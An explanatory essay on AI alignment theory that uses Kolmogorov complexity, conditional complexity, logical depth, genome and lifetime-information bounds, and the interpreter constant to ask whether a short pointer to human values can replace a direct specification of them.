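# Is a pointer to human values shorter than the values themselves? Description-length arguments and the role of the interpreter

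## The claim, and how description length is measured

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want. One thesis in the field, complexity of value, holds that human values take a great deal of information to write down. A common proposal for getting around this difficulty is to describe the values indirectly, by naming the people who hold them and a way of working them out. For example, "What these humans would conclude after reflection" is only seven words long. Writers on alignment disagree about whether such a phrase can replace a much longer specification, and much of the disagreement depends on what the length of a description measures.

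The alternative is to list what people value. In 1973 the moral philosopher William Frankena drew up a list of eighteen entries for things good for their own sake, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) ranks among the most comprehensive. The entries include life, consciousness, health, pleasure, truth, wisdom, beauty, friendship, the just distribution of goods, freedom, security, novelty and a good reputation. The list has no entry for the value that many people now find in wilderness or animal species, though Frankena might have replied that other entries cover it.

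Frankena's list is fewer than eighty words long, but only because its readers already know what friendship is and can tell a just distribution from an unjust one. A programmer who had to define every entry for a machine without that knowledge would have to write far more. The seven-word phrase also depends on what its reader already knows, so word counts alone don't show which of the two needs less information. To compare them fairly, we first have to specify what the reader knows.

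### What the thesis denies

The fullest statement of the thesis is an article on GreaterWrong from Arbital, an online reference work on alignment. It states the thesis as "There's no simple and non-meta solution to AI preferences." The article argues that if an AI had to do right things "without further looking at humans", and so could not take advice once it was finished, its preferences would need to contain a large amount of data.

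The first qualification restricts the thesis to an AI that gets nothing more from people once it is finished, so the thesis does not cover an AI that goes on to study them. The second is obscure, and the author explained it only after a commenter guessed its meaning wrong. A meta solution is anything that adds a level of indirection. The author's first example is coherent extrapolated volition, a 2004 proposal for an AI that acts on what humanity would want if it knew more. The thesis rules out a programmer deciding on the one true goal and hard-coding it.

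An alternative summary in the page history of LessWrong's *complexity of value* makes much the same distinction. It states that no algorithmically simple "object-level" goal, meaning one that directly describes the world to be created, yields a future of high value. The alternatives it lists are a rule that learns from labelled examples and a system that models humans to find out what they want. It describes both as "non-simple", but doesn't specify whether the complexity would be in the program or in the material the program learns from.

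So the thesis leaves room for a short indirect description, without asserting that one exists. Call such a description a pointer: it picks out values by their source, or by the process that yields them, and does not list them. Direct specification is the opposite course, writing the values themselves into the system item by item or as a formula. The argument that a pointer is far cheaper than direct specification enters through exactly this gap in the thesis. (What the thesis was meant to predict about AI systems that learn from human text later became a dispute of its own.)

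The Arbital article uses an imagined conversation to illustrate why a direct specification of values might be long. A programmer tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI, which first suggests a universe filled with tiny learning algorithms that all receive high rewards. After correction it suggests a human brain with a wire in the pleasure centre, and after more correction a human living in a perfect simulation. The programmer objects that relationships ought to be real, and the AI asks what a good relationship is. Each correction adds a fact that the earlier ones did not imply. The article introduces this as "a very bad example" that may still give the right intuition, which seems fair. The story illustrates how a specification could keep growing, but it gives no reason to think that the growth continues past any particular length.

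The thesis concerns practicality as well as length. It counts as true if no *viable and acceptable* method of building AI offers a reliably knowable simple specification. The article allows that a machine of perhaps a hundred states might in principle pick out human value by re-running evolution, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembled humanity. It sets this short program aside because of the computing power it would need and the harm it would do to the minds inside it.

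### Where the indirect description comes from

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky supplied the best-known pointer in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In its opening example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was, then extends the idea to everyone. The AI should act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we want to be and had matured together, and it should do so where different people's wishes agree.

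The AI has to find the humans, model their minds, work out how their wishes would develop, and act on the result. Yudkowsky calls the procedure for the third step the "dynamic". In his description, the AI takes what it knows about Fred's brain and the world, does "something complicated", and produces a reading of Fred's volition. The dynamic is the part of the pointer whose length is most uncertain.

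The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general approach indirect normativity and discussed it at length in chapter 13 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Designers who take this approach give the AI a procedure or a reference that determines its values. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading guide to the book, describes this as outsourcing the hard intellectual work to the AI. Bostrom was already using the name by 2012, when Christiano tried to turn the approach into a precise goal in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. Christiano did not think the result solved the problem of controlling AI.

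Pointing to human values is appealing partly because specifying them directly looked so bad. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine an enormously powerful genie that enforces any moral theory to the letter. Told to maximize pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating one experience forever. Muehlhauser and Helm expect similar problems with the other theories they consider, and recommend extrapolating people's values instead. They add that the values people would hold after reflection "might be simpler and easier to specify" than their current ones.

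If that were right, a pointer could be short just because its target was simple. MIRI, which published their chapter, soon took the opposite view. Its 2013 *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* says that even idealized human preferences take "a large chunk of Kolmogorov complexity" to describe, and also presents indirect normativity as the way to deal with that complexity. Both claims can hold only if the pointer is short even though its target is long. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, explains that a simple program might identify a very complex goal if it received the right complex inputs. He also wrote that nobody had yet proposed realistic pseudocode for such a program, so its shortness is a conjecture.

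### Bits, programs and machines

The description length of a thing is the number of bits needed to specify it in a given language. The theory that makes this exact uses programs as descriptions, so it starts with a universal machine, a computer that can run any program and so imitate any other computer. A laptop running the programming language LISP is universal if we ignore its memory limits, but a pocket calculator that only adds and multiplies is not. The choice of machine determines the language used to measure length.

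Choose one universal machine and keep to it. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the number of bits in the smallest program that makes this machine print x and then stop. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic information theory*, compares two 64-bit strings. One is "01" repeated 32 times, which a program can produce from roughly that instruction. The other has no visible pattern and presumably has no description shorter than the string itself. The gap in complexity between patterned and patternless strings widens as they grow. A run of ten thousand 1s needs only a short loop and the number 10,000, which takes fourteen bits.

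The definition can be extended from strings of bits to values. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, define the complexity of a function as the length of the shortest program that computes it to any requested precision. Suppose V is a function that takes a description of a possible future and returns a number for how good that future is. Then K(V) is the length of the shortest program that can score any possible future. Treating values as a function is already an idealization, since people's actual preferences are inconsistent, but without something like it there is nothing definite whose description length could be measured.

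Description length depends on the machine, but the difference between any two machines never exceeds a fixed number of bits. This number, the interpreter constant, is how many bits it takes to make one machine imitate the other. Because lengths depend on the machine, Grünwald and Vitányi call a bare statement of the form K(a) = b "not very meaningful".

Conditional complexity, written K(x|y), matters most for pointers. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. Let x be the record of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, and let y be the same record with every bit flipped. K(x) is almost certainly about 1,000 bits, but K(x|y) is only a few bits because the program just has to flip the bits back. The program can be short because y supplies the information, even though x itself is no simpler. The claim that a short program could find human values by studying humans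 is a claim about K(x|y), where x is human values and y is data about humans. Data that a system obtains from the world, and that its designers do not have to write, is called side information.

Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. There are 2^n strings of n bits. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k) programs of at most n−k bits, which is fewer than 2^(n−k+1), and each program outputs at most one string. So the share of n-bit strings that can be shortened by k bits or more is less than 2^(1−k). For k = 10, that is less than one string in 512.

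The Arbital article relies on this bound when it argues that no elegant principle will turn out to generate human values. It observes that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes compress to 990 bytes. The real share is far smaller, below one in 10^23, because ten bytes are eighty bits. The argument's weak point is that the bound describes strings drawn at random, whereas evolution and culture produced human values by processes that may or may not have short descriptions. The article concedes that it has "no central demonstration" that every simple proposal must fail. The bound does place the burden of proof on anyone who offers a one-line formula for human value, who must give a reason to think that human values are among the rare compressible objects. The article also says in the same passage that no simple instruction to an AI will happen to aim at good outcomes. Taken alone, that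 claim would exclude pointers too, and the thesis allows them only because it includes the word "non-meta".

No program can compute K, even for ordinary strings, so we cannot settle the matter by calculating K(V). Suppose some program did compute K. A second program could then use it to take a number m, search through the strings in order, and print the first whose complexity is at least m. If the fixed part of this second program is 1,000 bits, and writing down m takes at most about 2 log m more (with logarithms to base 2), then for m = 1,100 the total is about 1,020 bits. This 1,020-bit description would produce a string whose shortest description is at least 1,100 bits. That is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist.

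It is still possible to bound K from above. Any program that outputs x shows that K(x) is no greater than that program's length, and ordinary file compressors such as gzip routinely yield such bounds. Lower bounds are much harder to prove. Grünwald and Vitányi show that a sound formal system can prove only finitely many strings incompressible, although most strings are very nearly so. Hutter's "presumably" is therefore appropriate, even for only 64 bits. Any number of bits given for human values is either a bound or an illustration.

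### The two positions

Let V be the values in question and D the data about people that an AI can collect. The pointer argument then has two premises:

1. Direct specification of V takes very many bits, because K(V) is large.
2. Given D, a short program works out V, because K(V|D) is small, and the designers do not have to write D.

It follows that designers who use a pointer have far less to write than designers who specify the values directly.

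Yudkowsky made an early version of the reply to this argument in the 2004 paper that introduced the best-known pointer. In it, he objects to people who would give an AI their own Ten Commandments. He writes that such rules "only make sense if you're already a human", because human listeners share an emotional psychology that the speaker relies on without noticing. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* makes a similar point about the word "right", which is not the "actual computable question" that a designer has to give the AI. The computation it sketches starts from everything people currently value, including Frankena's list, and adds the arguments that might change their minds. It also needs conditions that separate valid arguments from things like a rotating pattern of pixels that hacks the viewer's brain. The phrase "what these humans would conclude after reflection"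 leaves out all of these details.

The interpreter reply, in its general form, is that K(V) is large but the second premise is wrong. An interpreter here is anything that turns the pointer into definite values, such as a machine, a language, a body of concepts or a trained model.

1. A pointer yields definite values only through an interpreter, so its length means nothing until someone has specified the interpreter.
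2. An interpreter for which the seven-word phrase is enough already contains concepts of a human, a conclusion and proper reflection, along with assumptions about what counts as a mistake.
3. Data about people does not supply all of those concepts and assumptions by itself.

If these premises hold, the interpreter contains the information missing from the phrase, so the phrase's short length doesn't measure how much information is needed to specify human values.

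## What a short pointer implies about how complex values are

Suppose a pointer needs no outside help. A programmer writes it as a program p, the machine runs p without any input, and p computes V, the function that scores possible futures. Write |p| for the length of p in bits. K(V) is the length of the shortest program that computes V, and p is one of the programs that compute it, so:

K(V) ≤ |p|

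The inequality holds however p computes V. The program might contain a list of goods, a formula, or instructions for simulating a whole species while it reflects on what it wants. In every case p is a description of V, so it must be at least as long as the shortest description of V.

The phrase "What these humans would conclude after reflection" is 49 characters long including spaces, or 392 bits at eight bits a character. If a machine could run those bits as a complete program that outputs human values, K(V) on that machine would be at most 392 bits. Human values would then be simpler than almost any record of 400 coin tosses. An older wording of LessWrong's article on complexity of value states the thesis as the claim that human values "have high Kolmogorov complexity", and a short self-contained pointer would refute that claim.

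The inequality also limits which value functions a short pointer can specify. Fewer than 2^393 programs are 392 bits or shorter, and every value function they compute is simple. If K(V) is a billion bits, a short self-contained pointer may well produce some value function, but it won't be V.

So nobody can consistently hold that human values are complex, that a short pointer picks them out, and that the pointer is self-contained. MIRI, for example, held that values are complex and that indirect normativity deals with the complexity. Anyone who keeps both claims has to deny that the pointer is self-contained, or compare its length with something other than K(V). There are three ways to do this: the pointer may be shorter than an explicit list of values, shorter if data about the world don't count toward its length, or shorter than any program that computes the values in a reasonable time.

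### Shorter than a list

A list is one kind of description, but it may be much longer than necessary. Storing the first million digits of π takes over three million bits, while a program that calculates them needs only a method for computing π and the number of digits to produce. Similarly, a pointer to human values could easily be shorter than a list of verdicts on every moral dilemma that people have ever argued about.

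A pointer could be shorter than a list of verdicts only because the verdicts had a short description all along. The length of the list is an upper bound on K(V), but it doesn't show how far below that bound K(V) lies. In Arbital's imagined conversation about worthwhile happiness, the programmer keeps adding corrections. These make the list longer, but they raise K(V) only if no simple rule generates them, which the article supposes for the sake of argument. A defender of pointers who relies on this comparison can show that a pointer is shorter than hand-written ethics, but must give up the premise that K(V) is large.

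### Shorter given data about people

The usual pointer argument is that K(V|D) is small, not that p is self-contained. Here D is data about people that the system collects for itself. An inequality called the chain rule shows what this requires of the data.

Take the shortest program for D, which is K(D) bits long, and the shortest program that computes V from D, which is K(V|D) bits long. Join them with a few instructions that run the program for D and feed its output to the other program. The joined program computes V without any input, so its length is an upper bound on K(V):

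K(V) ≤ K(D) + K(V|D) + a logarithmic term

The logarithmic term accounts for a marker that shows the machine where the program for D ends. With the standard code Grünwald and Vitányi describe, the marker for a billion-bit program takes about 60 bits.

Now suppose that K(V) is a billion bits and that a 10,000-bit program computes V from D. By the chain rule, K(D) must be at least 999.99 million bits, less the 60 or so for the marker. The pointer can be this short only because nearly all of the billion bits are in the data.

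DNA compression is a working example of this kind of accounting. The science writer Dynomight, in *How Much Information is in DNA?*, compares two ways of compressing a person's DNA, counting both inherited copies. The best general methods compress it to about 4.6 billion bits. Other methods get it below 120 million by storing a reference genome separately and recording only where the person differs from it. The compressed size doesn't include the reference. A hospital that already has the reference needs much less storage for each new patient, but this doesn't make the patient's DNA any simpler.

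The saving for AI designers would be just as real, because they would have to write only p, not the information in the libraries, recordings and living people that the system can study. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* argues that the complexity of values given a snapshot of the internet is much lower than K(V) and much more relevant. The essay itself describes a more concrete version, in which the designers supply a bibliography of trusted texts and a program that connects their words to the AI's own concepts. Most of the content would then come from existing books.

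But the chain rule implies only that the data must contain the bits, not that a short program can extract them. A billion coin tosses also have a complexity of about a billion bits, yet they leave K(V|D) just as large as K(V). Records of human behaviour are obviously more relevant to human values than coin tosses are, but that doesn't mean they determine those values, and according to the interpreter reply they don't.

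### Shorter if running time is free

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, even if that program takes a trillion years to run. So a pointer could be shorter than every specification of values that anyone could run in practice, even if the pointer needed no data.

*Measuring complexity* (2019) uses a protein to illustrate the trade-off between a program's length and its speed. A program that prints the positions of the protein's electrons and nuclei from a stored table is very long but very fast. One that calculates the same structure from quantum mechanics is much shorter but much slower, and only this shorter program determines the protein's Kolmogorov complexity.

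Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed a measure of the computation that a program's length doesn't capture. In *Complexity in the Universe*, he defines an object's logical depth as "the plausible number of computational steps in an object's causal history". A long row of zeros is shallow because a tiny program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because no program much shorter than the string can produce it, and the quickest way to produce it is to copy it out. The second million digits of π may well be deep. They look random, and the only known short programs for them need a long calculation, although nobody has proved that no short and fast program exists.

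Bennett gives a more exact definition in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012). An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps can itself be compressed by at least s bits. Any such program is therefore at least s bits longer than the shortest program for the object, up to a constant. If values are deep, a specification that finishes in time to be useful needs those s extra bits.

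Arbital's hundred-state machine, which finds human values by re-running evolution, is an extreme case of a short, slow program. If it is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a simple computer, with a tape of 0s and 1s, its rule table has 200 entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each entry needs nine bits to give a symbol to write, a direction to move and a next state, so the whole machine can be described in roughly 1,800 bits.

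If that machine picked out human values, K(V) would be at most 1,800 bits plus a constant, and the claim that values have high Kolmogorov complexity would be false by an enormous margin. Arbital's thesis would still hold, but only because it excludes methods that are not viable and acceptable. The thesis is therefore about the length of programs that people could and should run, even though it borrows Kolmogorov's vocabulary. The pointer argument's premise that K(V) is large needs the same restriction, which rules out the hundred-state machine both as a counterexample to the premise and as a usable pointer.

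Running time also matters for pointers that use data. Bennett calls one object deep relative to another if every near-shortest program that computes the first from the second runs slowly. Human values could be deep relative to everything we know about humans. A short program might compute them from a set of brain scans by simulating a thousand years of discussion among the people scanned. K(V|D) would then be small, but the designers would still have no way to find out what V was.

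On the other hand, data can save computation as well as bits. Bennett's slow growth law implies that no fast deterministic process turns shallow objects into deep ones, but a system that studies people starts from something deep. Bennett notes that even a single DNA molecule contains evidence of the long history that produced it. An AI that can examine the result does not have to repeat evolution's part of the computation.

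### Whether values are typical strings

This leaves open whether K(V) is large. Arbital's general argument that it is large relies on the bound for random strings. Using the bound this way assumes that all strings of a given length are equally likely, which is true of coin tosses but not of anything with a causal history.

Someone who saw a million digits of π without recognising them, and who reasoned only from that bound, would be almost certain that the digits had no short description.

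A version of the bound applies to strings produced by a process with a computable probability distribution P. The entropy of P is, roughly, the average number of bits needed to report which string came out. Grünwald and Vitányi show that the average Kolmogorov complexity of the strings is never below the entropy of P and exceeds it by at most K(P) plus a constant. The entropy is 1,000 bits for 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, about 469 bits for 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and zero for a process that always gives the same result. In the zero-entropy case, the result is about as simple as the process.

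Applied to values, the theorem turns a question about strings into one about evolution and culture, namely how many ways human values could have turned out and how evenly probability is spread over them. Bennett discusses genomes in much the same way, saying that the information in a genome measures how far the need to survive leaves it undetermined. For example, proteins that do apparently identical jobs in different species differ by several per cent. Bennett calls such differences "frozen accidents" because they could just as well have evolved otherwise. He also points out that organised objects contain less information than random strings of the same length, because their parts have to work together.

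If he is right, the variety of things people care about is poor evidence that K(V) is large. Perhaps any intelligent species that raises helpless young in groups comes to value affection and cooperation. Specifying those two items on Frankena's list would then take almost no bits beyond a description of such a species. A sense of humour that could easily have developed differently would take many more bits to specify, though most people would consider it less important. Arbitrariness makes K(V) large, and nobody has measured how arbitrary human values are.

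Some people think the arbitrariness might disappear. A commenter on *Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* writes that, with infinite computing power, one could work out human values from "just a few bits", because simple physical laws generate both human experience and the brain's reward signals. An abstract in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) suggests that a short and fast program might compute the universe's entire history, including quantum events that only look random, and states that no physical evidence rules this out.

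Bennett imagines replacing every chance event in Earth's history with the output of a deterministic rule that merely looks random. The resulting plants and animals would be about as deep as ours and have very little Kolmogorov complexity, but they would be different from ours, with different frozen accidents. If chance events in our own history really were random, a program that reproduces our values has to include the outcomes of the events that shaped them. Even if physics is deterministic, the program still has to specify where in the universe to find us. The claim of "just a few bits" therefore depends on an unsettled question in physics and leaves out the bits needed to locate us.

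### The genome as an upper bound

The most popular upper bound on the complexity of human values comes from DNA. A single copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four types, so it takes two bits to record, for a total of 6.2 billion bits, or roughly 775 megabytes. General-purpose compression reduces that by about a quarter.

*Kolomogorov complexity of human values* argues that the complexity of human values, leaving aside history and social context, is at most on the order of that of the genome. A program could start with the human genome, the genomes of enough crops to feed a society, some basic biochemistry and some facts about Earth's climate. With unlimited computing power, it could use these to simulate whole societies of people and study them until it found out what they value.

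This is K(V) ≤ |p| again, with a very large p, and |p| includes every part of the program. Besides the genome, p contains the laws of physics, the starting conditions and the machinery that turns DNA into a body. *A nonclassical symbolic theory of working memory, mental computations, and mental set* (2009) makes a similar point about the brain: the procedure that translates the genetic code into an untrained brain counts towards that brain's size. The paper assumes that the procedure is fairly small, which seems plausible. The part of p that reads values off the simulated societies is harder to estimate. The essay describes it only as running "enough research", and the two sides of the pointer debate disagree about what counts as getting that research right.

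The bound is far too generous in another respect, since most of what a genome does has no obvious connection with values. Dynomight tries to estimate how short human DNA could get and still produce a person with the same looks and abilities, and guesses that 75 to 98 per cent of it could be removed, though the essay says nobody really knows. That would leave 30 to 375 megabytes of the 12 billion bits in both copies. (The essay's own range is twice as high because it counts the two bits per base pair twice.)

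### What upbringing and culture add

The main objection to the genome bound is that people get much of what they value after conception. *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* argues that the genome could hardly specify these values directly. A child learns the concept of death, and the brain probably doesn't store it at a location the genes could predict. The genome therefore cannot specify circuitry that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening. If so, many values that look innate must develop through experience.

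*Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* cites the AI researcher Steven Byrnes's estimate that the brain's innate steering system would take thousands of lines of pseudocode. A commenter on the post replies that a short reward function does not limit the complexity of the values a brain learns from it, because the brain also learns from a lifetime of complicated experience. According to the 2009 theory of working memory, an untrained brain should need only megabytes to describe, but a twenty-year-old's brain should need terabytes, more than a 700-megabyte genome could hold.

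The objection is sound, but the chain rule gives a corrected bound. Let G be a person's genome and E everything they have learned from their surroundings. Then K(V) is at most K(G) + K(E), plus the length of a program that computes V from G and E, plus a logarithmic term as before. The question is then how large K(E) can be.

The amount of information a person takes in over a lifetime may be surprisingly small. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews nearly a century of measurements and finds that people take in and act on about 10 bits per second. A fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and English text carries only about one bit per character because so much of it is predictable. Competitors who memorise a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded absorb about 12 bits a second. At 10 bits a second, a person who never slept would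 take in about 4 gigabytes in a hundred years. *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (2011) reports an older estimate by Landauer of about 240 megabytes for a lifetime, based on two bits a second and some forgetting.

The senses deliver far more than this, around a billion bits a second, but Zheng and Meister argue that the brain doesn't absorb much of it unconsciously. They cite a well-known experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, so that the edges the kittens saw covered about 40 degrees of orientation instead of the usual 180. The kittens' visual systems partly rewired themselves to match, but even a perfect adjustment to the new range would amount to log(180/40), or about two bits.

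On these figures, a genome and a century of experience come to less than 5 gigabytes. This is hard to reconcile with estimates of terabytes for a trained brain, unless those estimates measure the length of a list of connections. Zheng and Meister's own estimate does, counting 10^14 synapses at five bits each to get about 50 terabytes, which they call "a vast overestimate" of what a brain stores. Random variation in how brains grow would add some incompressible detail, though much of it may make no difference to what a person values. The 10-bit figure is also limited, because it comes from tasks with right answers and, as Zheng and Meister acknowledge, leaves out activities like dancing and dreaming. A cautious upper limit for one person would therefore be 50 terabytes, though a limit of a few gigabytes is more likely.

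These limits apply to one person, but the pointer refers to "these humans". Adding more people raises the total, but by much less than a full lifetime each, because a description needs to include a shared language or a widely read book only once.

*Kolomogorov complexity of human values* also estimates how much about human values would need to be written out for a moderately superhuman AI, and gets a range from 10^8 to 10^12 bytes. The low end is a guess at what parents know about raising children. The high end is a library of a hundred thick, well-illustrated textbooks on each of a hundred subjects. The library and the genome can't both measure K(V), because the library is more than a thousand times larger. It is larger largely because it is meant for a reader with limited computation, whereas the genome bound assumes a computer that can simulate entire societies.

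Every one of these numbers is an upper limit or a guess. The closest thing to a lower limit is Bennett's estimate that two cells from opposite ends of an animal share at least a hundred megabits or so of frozen accidents. But that estimate is for genomes, which also contain information unrelated to values, such as how to build a liver.

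## How the choice of interpreter changes the length

All of these figures assume one fixed machine. The invariance theorem states exactly how the interpreter constant limits the effect of changing it. For a universal machine U, any other machine W and any string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_W(x) + c

The subscripts name the machines, and the interpreter constant c is the length of a program that makes U imitate W. This length depends on the two machines but not on x.

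Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*, prove the theorem by numbering all the possible machines and building a universal machine U that counts the zeros at the start of its input. When U reaches the first 1, it runs the rest of the input on the machine with that number. Suppose W is machine number 500. Then 500 zeros, a 1 and W's shortest program for x form a program for x on U, so c is at most 501 bits. A version of U that reads the number in binary, with a padding zero before each of its nine digits to show where the number ends, needs only 19 bits. The theorem also holds for conditional complexity, so K(V|D), which the pointer argument needs to be small, depends on the machine too.

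### When the constant matters

Kolmogorov expected c to be small in practice. In a 1965 passage that Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote, he supposed that reasonable machines would agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would be effectively unique. The novel has roughly three million characters, so a few hundred bits would be negligible. Kolmogorov was guessing, but interpreters for simple languages can be tiny. An entry on the website of the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure programs, describes a universal machine for a language called binary lambda calculus. The interpreter takes 232 bits when written in that language.

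Mathematicians can usually ignore c because their theorems concern strings that grow without limit while c stays the same. A constant of 1,000 bits is a millionth of the complexity of a billion-bit random string, but it can exceed the complexity of a short string. *LT^2C^2* (2013), a paper on short sequences, calls the dependence on the machine "a fundamental problem" for them, because for any sequence there is a machine on which it has minimal complexity.

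Human values are a single fixed object, so there is no series of ever-longer objects over which c becomes negligible. Whether a million bits is long depends on how it compares with c, which can be arbitrarily large.

*Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) gives an extreme case. If s is the record of a million fair coin tosses, it almost certainly has no short program on an ordinary universal machine. Suppose a second machine prints s when its input is 0 and, when its input starts with 1, runs the rest of the input on the ordinary machine. The second machine is also universal, because it can run every ordinary program with one extra bit added. The complexity of s on this machine is one bit.

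The constant is very different in the two directions. The second machine needs one bit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the second, because its program has to supply s, which is built into the second machine.

### Accounting for the phrase

A program that predicts English well can store "What these humans would conclude after reflection" in far fewer than the 392 bits of plain text by giving shorter codes to likelier continuations. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) cites two earlier estimates for English, 1.4 bits per character from conventional compression and 1.12 from neural networks. *Know Your Limits* (2025) gives 0.85 bits per byte (the size of one character) for Wikipedia text compressed with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. At these rates the 49 characters would need between 42 and 69 bits, so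 50 is a fair round number. It may be a little low, because the rates are averages over long texts, where earlier sentences help predict later ones.

The phrase is the same in both cases, so the difference of about 340 bits must come from the predictor. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) notes that a universal compression algorithm starts with no knowledge of the text and learns about it as it goes, whereas a language model is trained in advance. Gzip, which also starts with no knowledge, would hardly shorten a 49-character phrase.

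Even with the predictor, the 50 bits only identify the sentence. A reader who decodes them gets seven English words and still has to turn those words into values.

Assume, purely for illustration, that human values take a million bits on some plain machine U. Suppose also that an interpreter W produces them from the 392-bit phrase and data D about people. The chain rule, with the interpreter's cost added, then gives:

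K_U(V) ≤ c + 392 + K_U(D) + a logarithmic term

So c and K_U(D) must add up to at least 999,608 bits, apart from the logarithmic term. With the 50-bit encoding, the minimum rises to 999,950 because W must then include the predictor as well. If the data contained only 600,000 bits, the interpreter would need about 400,000. The required total is the same whether someone writes the interpreter by hand, evolves it or trains it.

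As with data, the inequality sets a minimum size for the interpreter but doesn't show that it contains the right information. A language model with a billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, occupies 16 billion bits, 16,000 times the required amount, whatever those bits contain.

### A one-bit pointer and a human computer

If we replace Müller's coin tosses with a program for human values, we get a universal machine on which the input 0 means human values. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a language like this, which encodes the right account of a person's wants and failings as "0" and gives every rival account an extremely long code. A designer with such a machine would need only a one-bit pointer, but would first have to write out human values in full to build the machine.

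A human brain is a less obviously rigged choice of interpreter. Imagine a person in an empty room with an infinitely large notebook, who reads instructions in English and writes down a string of symbols as output. If this person never dies and never makes a mistake, the room is a universal machine, because the person can carry out any program by hand. The instruction "Run the following Python program:" takes fewer than 300 bits at eight bits a character, so a string's shortest description for the person is at most 300 bits longer than its shortest description for a Python interpreter. To imitate the person, the Python interpreter would need a description of a human brain.

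On this machine, "the woman at the end of the street is a witch" is a short hypothesis because the person in the room already knows about women, streets and witches. An ordinary computer would need a program for a mind with strange powers. The theory doesn't forbid using a person as the machine, but a description can be short on it partly because the person's brain has already learned a great deal from the world.

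The witch comes from a joke by the novelist Robert Heinlein about Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are better. Yudkowsky discusses the joke in a 2007 essay, *Occam's Razor*, on the website Read the Sequences, and gives the interpreter reply almost in full. He argues that the length of an English sentence is a poor measure of complexity because the words are labels for concepts the listener shares, and "the receiver has already stored the complexity in them". Shortening the whole accusation to "Fnord!" doesn't make it simpler, because the speaker must first tell the listener what "Fnord!" means.

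Yudkowsky's other example is lightning. The Norse could explain it briefly as the work of an angry and powerful agent, whereas Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, take a human a long time to learn. But he points out that a program that simulates Maxwell's equations is enormously easier to write than one that simulates a mind capable of anger. People find anger simple because they cannot see the neural circuitry behind it.

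Yudkowsky also shows that a short hypothesis may not shorten the description of the data. Someone who blames the witch for the sequence 0101010101 still has to say that she made the sequence come out 0101010101, so mentioning her only makes the message longer. He attributes the apparent brevity of "A witch did it" to the word "it", which stands for the whole sequence. The word "reflection" in the seven-word pointer could have the same weakness if the reader still has to be told which changes of mind count.

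A year later, in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008), on the same site, Yudkowsky applied the point to AI. The title comes from a television episode in which a spaceship captain pries a lever off the bridge of a captured alien ship, installs it on his own, and can then make his ship dematerialize. Yudkowsky compares this with AI programs that store lines such as "(apple is-a fruit)". When one person says "apple" to another, the five letters set off machinery for recognising, handling and eating apples. In a program without that machinery, the letters are like a lever connected to nothing. He suggests that people overlook the machinery because it is always there, while words come and go.

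The essay extends the argument from words to data. Some people had proposed making an AI kind by raising it with kind parents. Yudkowsky replies that responding to an environment takes more machinery than behaving the same way everywhere. An animal that grows fur only in cold weather needs all the machinery for growing fur, plus a way to sense cold and trigger the growth. Likewise, sending a lizard to college would not educate it. By this argument, data about people can't give values to a system that lacks the right way of learning from that data.

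That seems right, but the lizard example only shows that the learner matters. A designer might still not have to write much to get a good one. Yudkowsky also allows that silicon could have the same machinery for apples as a brain does. He was criticizing programs that contain a word without any such machinery behind it, and language models trained on human text are a different case.

### The search for a natural machine

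If one machine were the natural one, we could measure every description on it and treat a short length on a rigged machine as an artefact. Müller tried to identify natural machines, using the idea that unnatural ones, such as the one with a million coin tosses built in, are hard to imitate.

To make this precise, he fed random bits to a universal machine. A few bits of input can turn one machine into another, just as an initial 1 turns the rigged machine into the ordinary one, so random input produces a random walk from machine to machine. If the walk settled into spending a fixed share of its time at each machine, those shares would measure naturalness, and rigged machines would have very small shares.

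The walk does not settle down. Müller constructed an endless series of universal machines in which the first turns into the second unless the next bit is 0, the second turns into the third unless the next two bits are both 0, and so on. The chance of leaving the series is 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third, and so on, so a walk that enters at the first machine has a probability of about 0.29 of staying in the series forever and never revisiting a machine.

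Müller also found restricted sets of machines on which the walk does settle, but none of these sets is uniquely natural. One can reshuffle the outputs of every machine in such a set by a fixed rule, such as swapping two particular strings wherever they appear. The walk settles equally well on the reshuffled machines, but it can give different strings the high probabilities. He interprets the reshuffling as renaming the objects that the strings describe, and argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on machines will face this problem.

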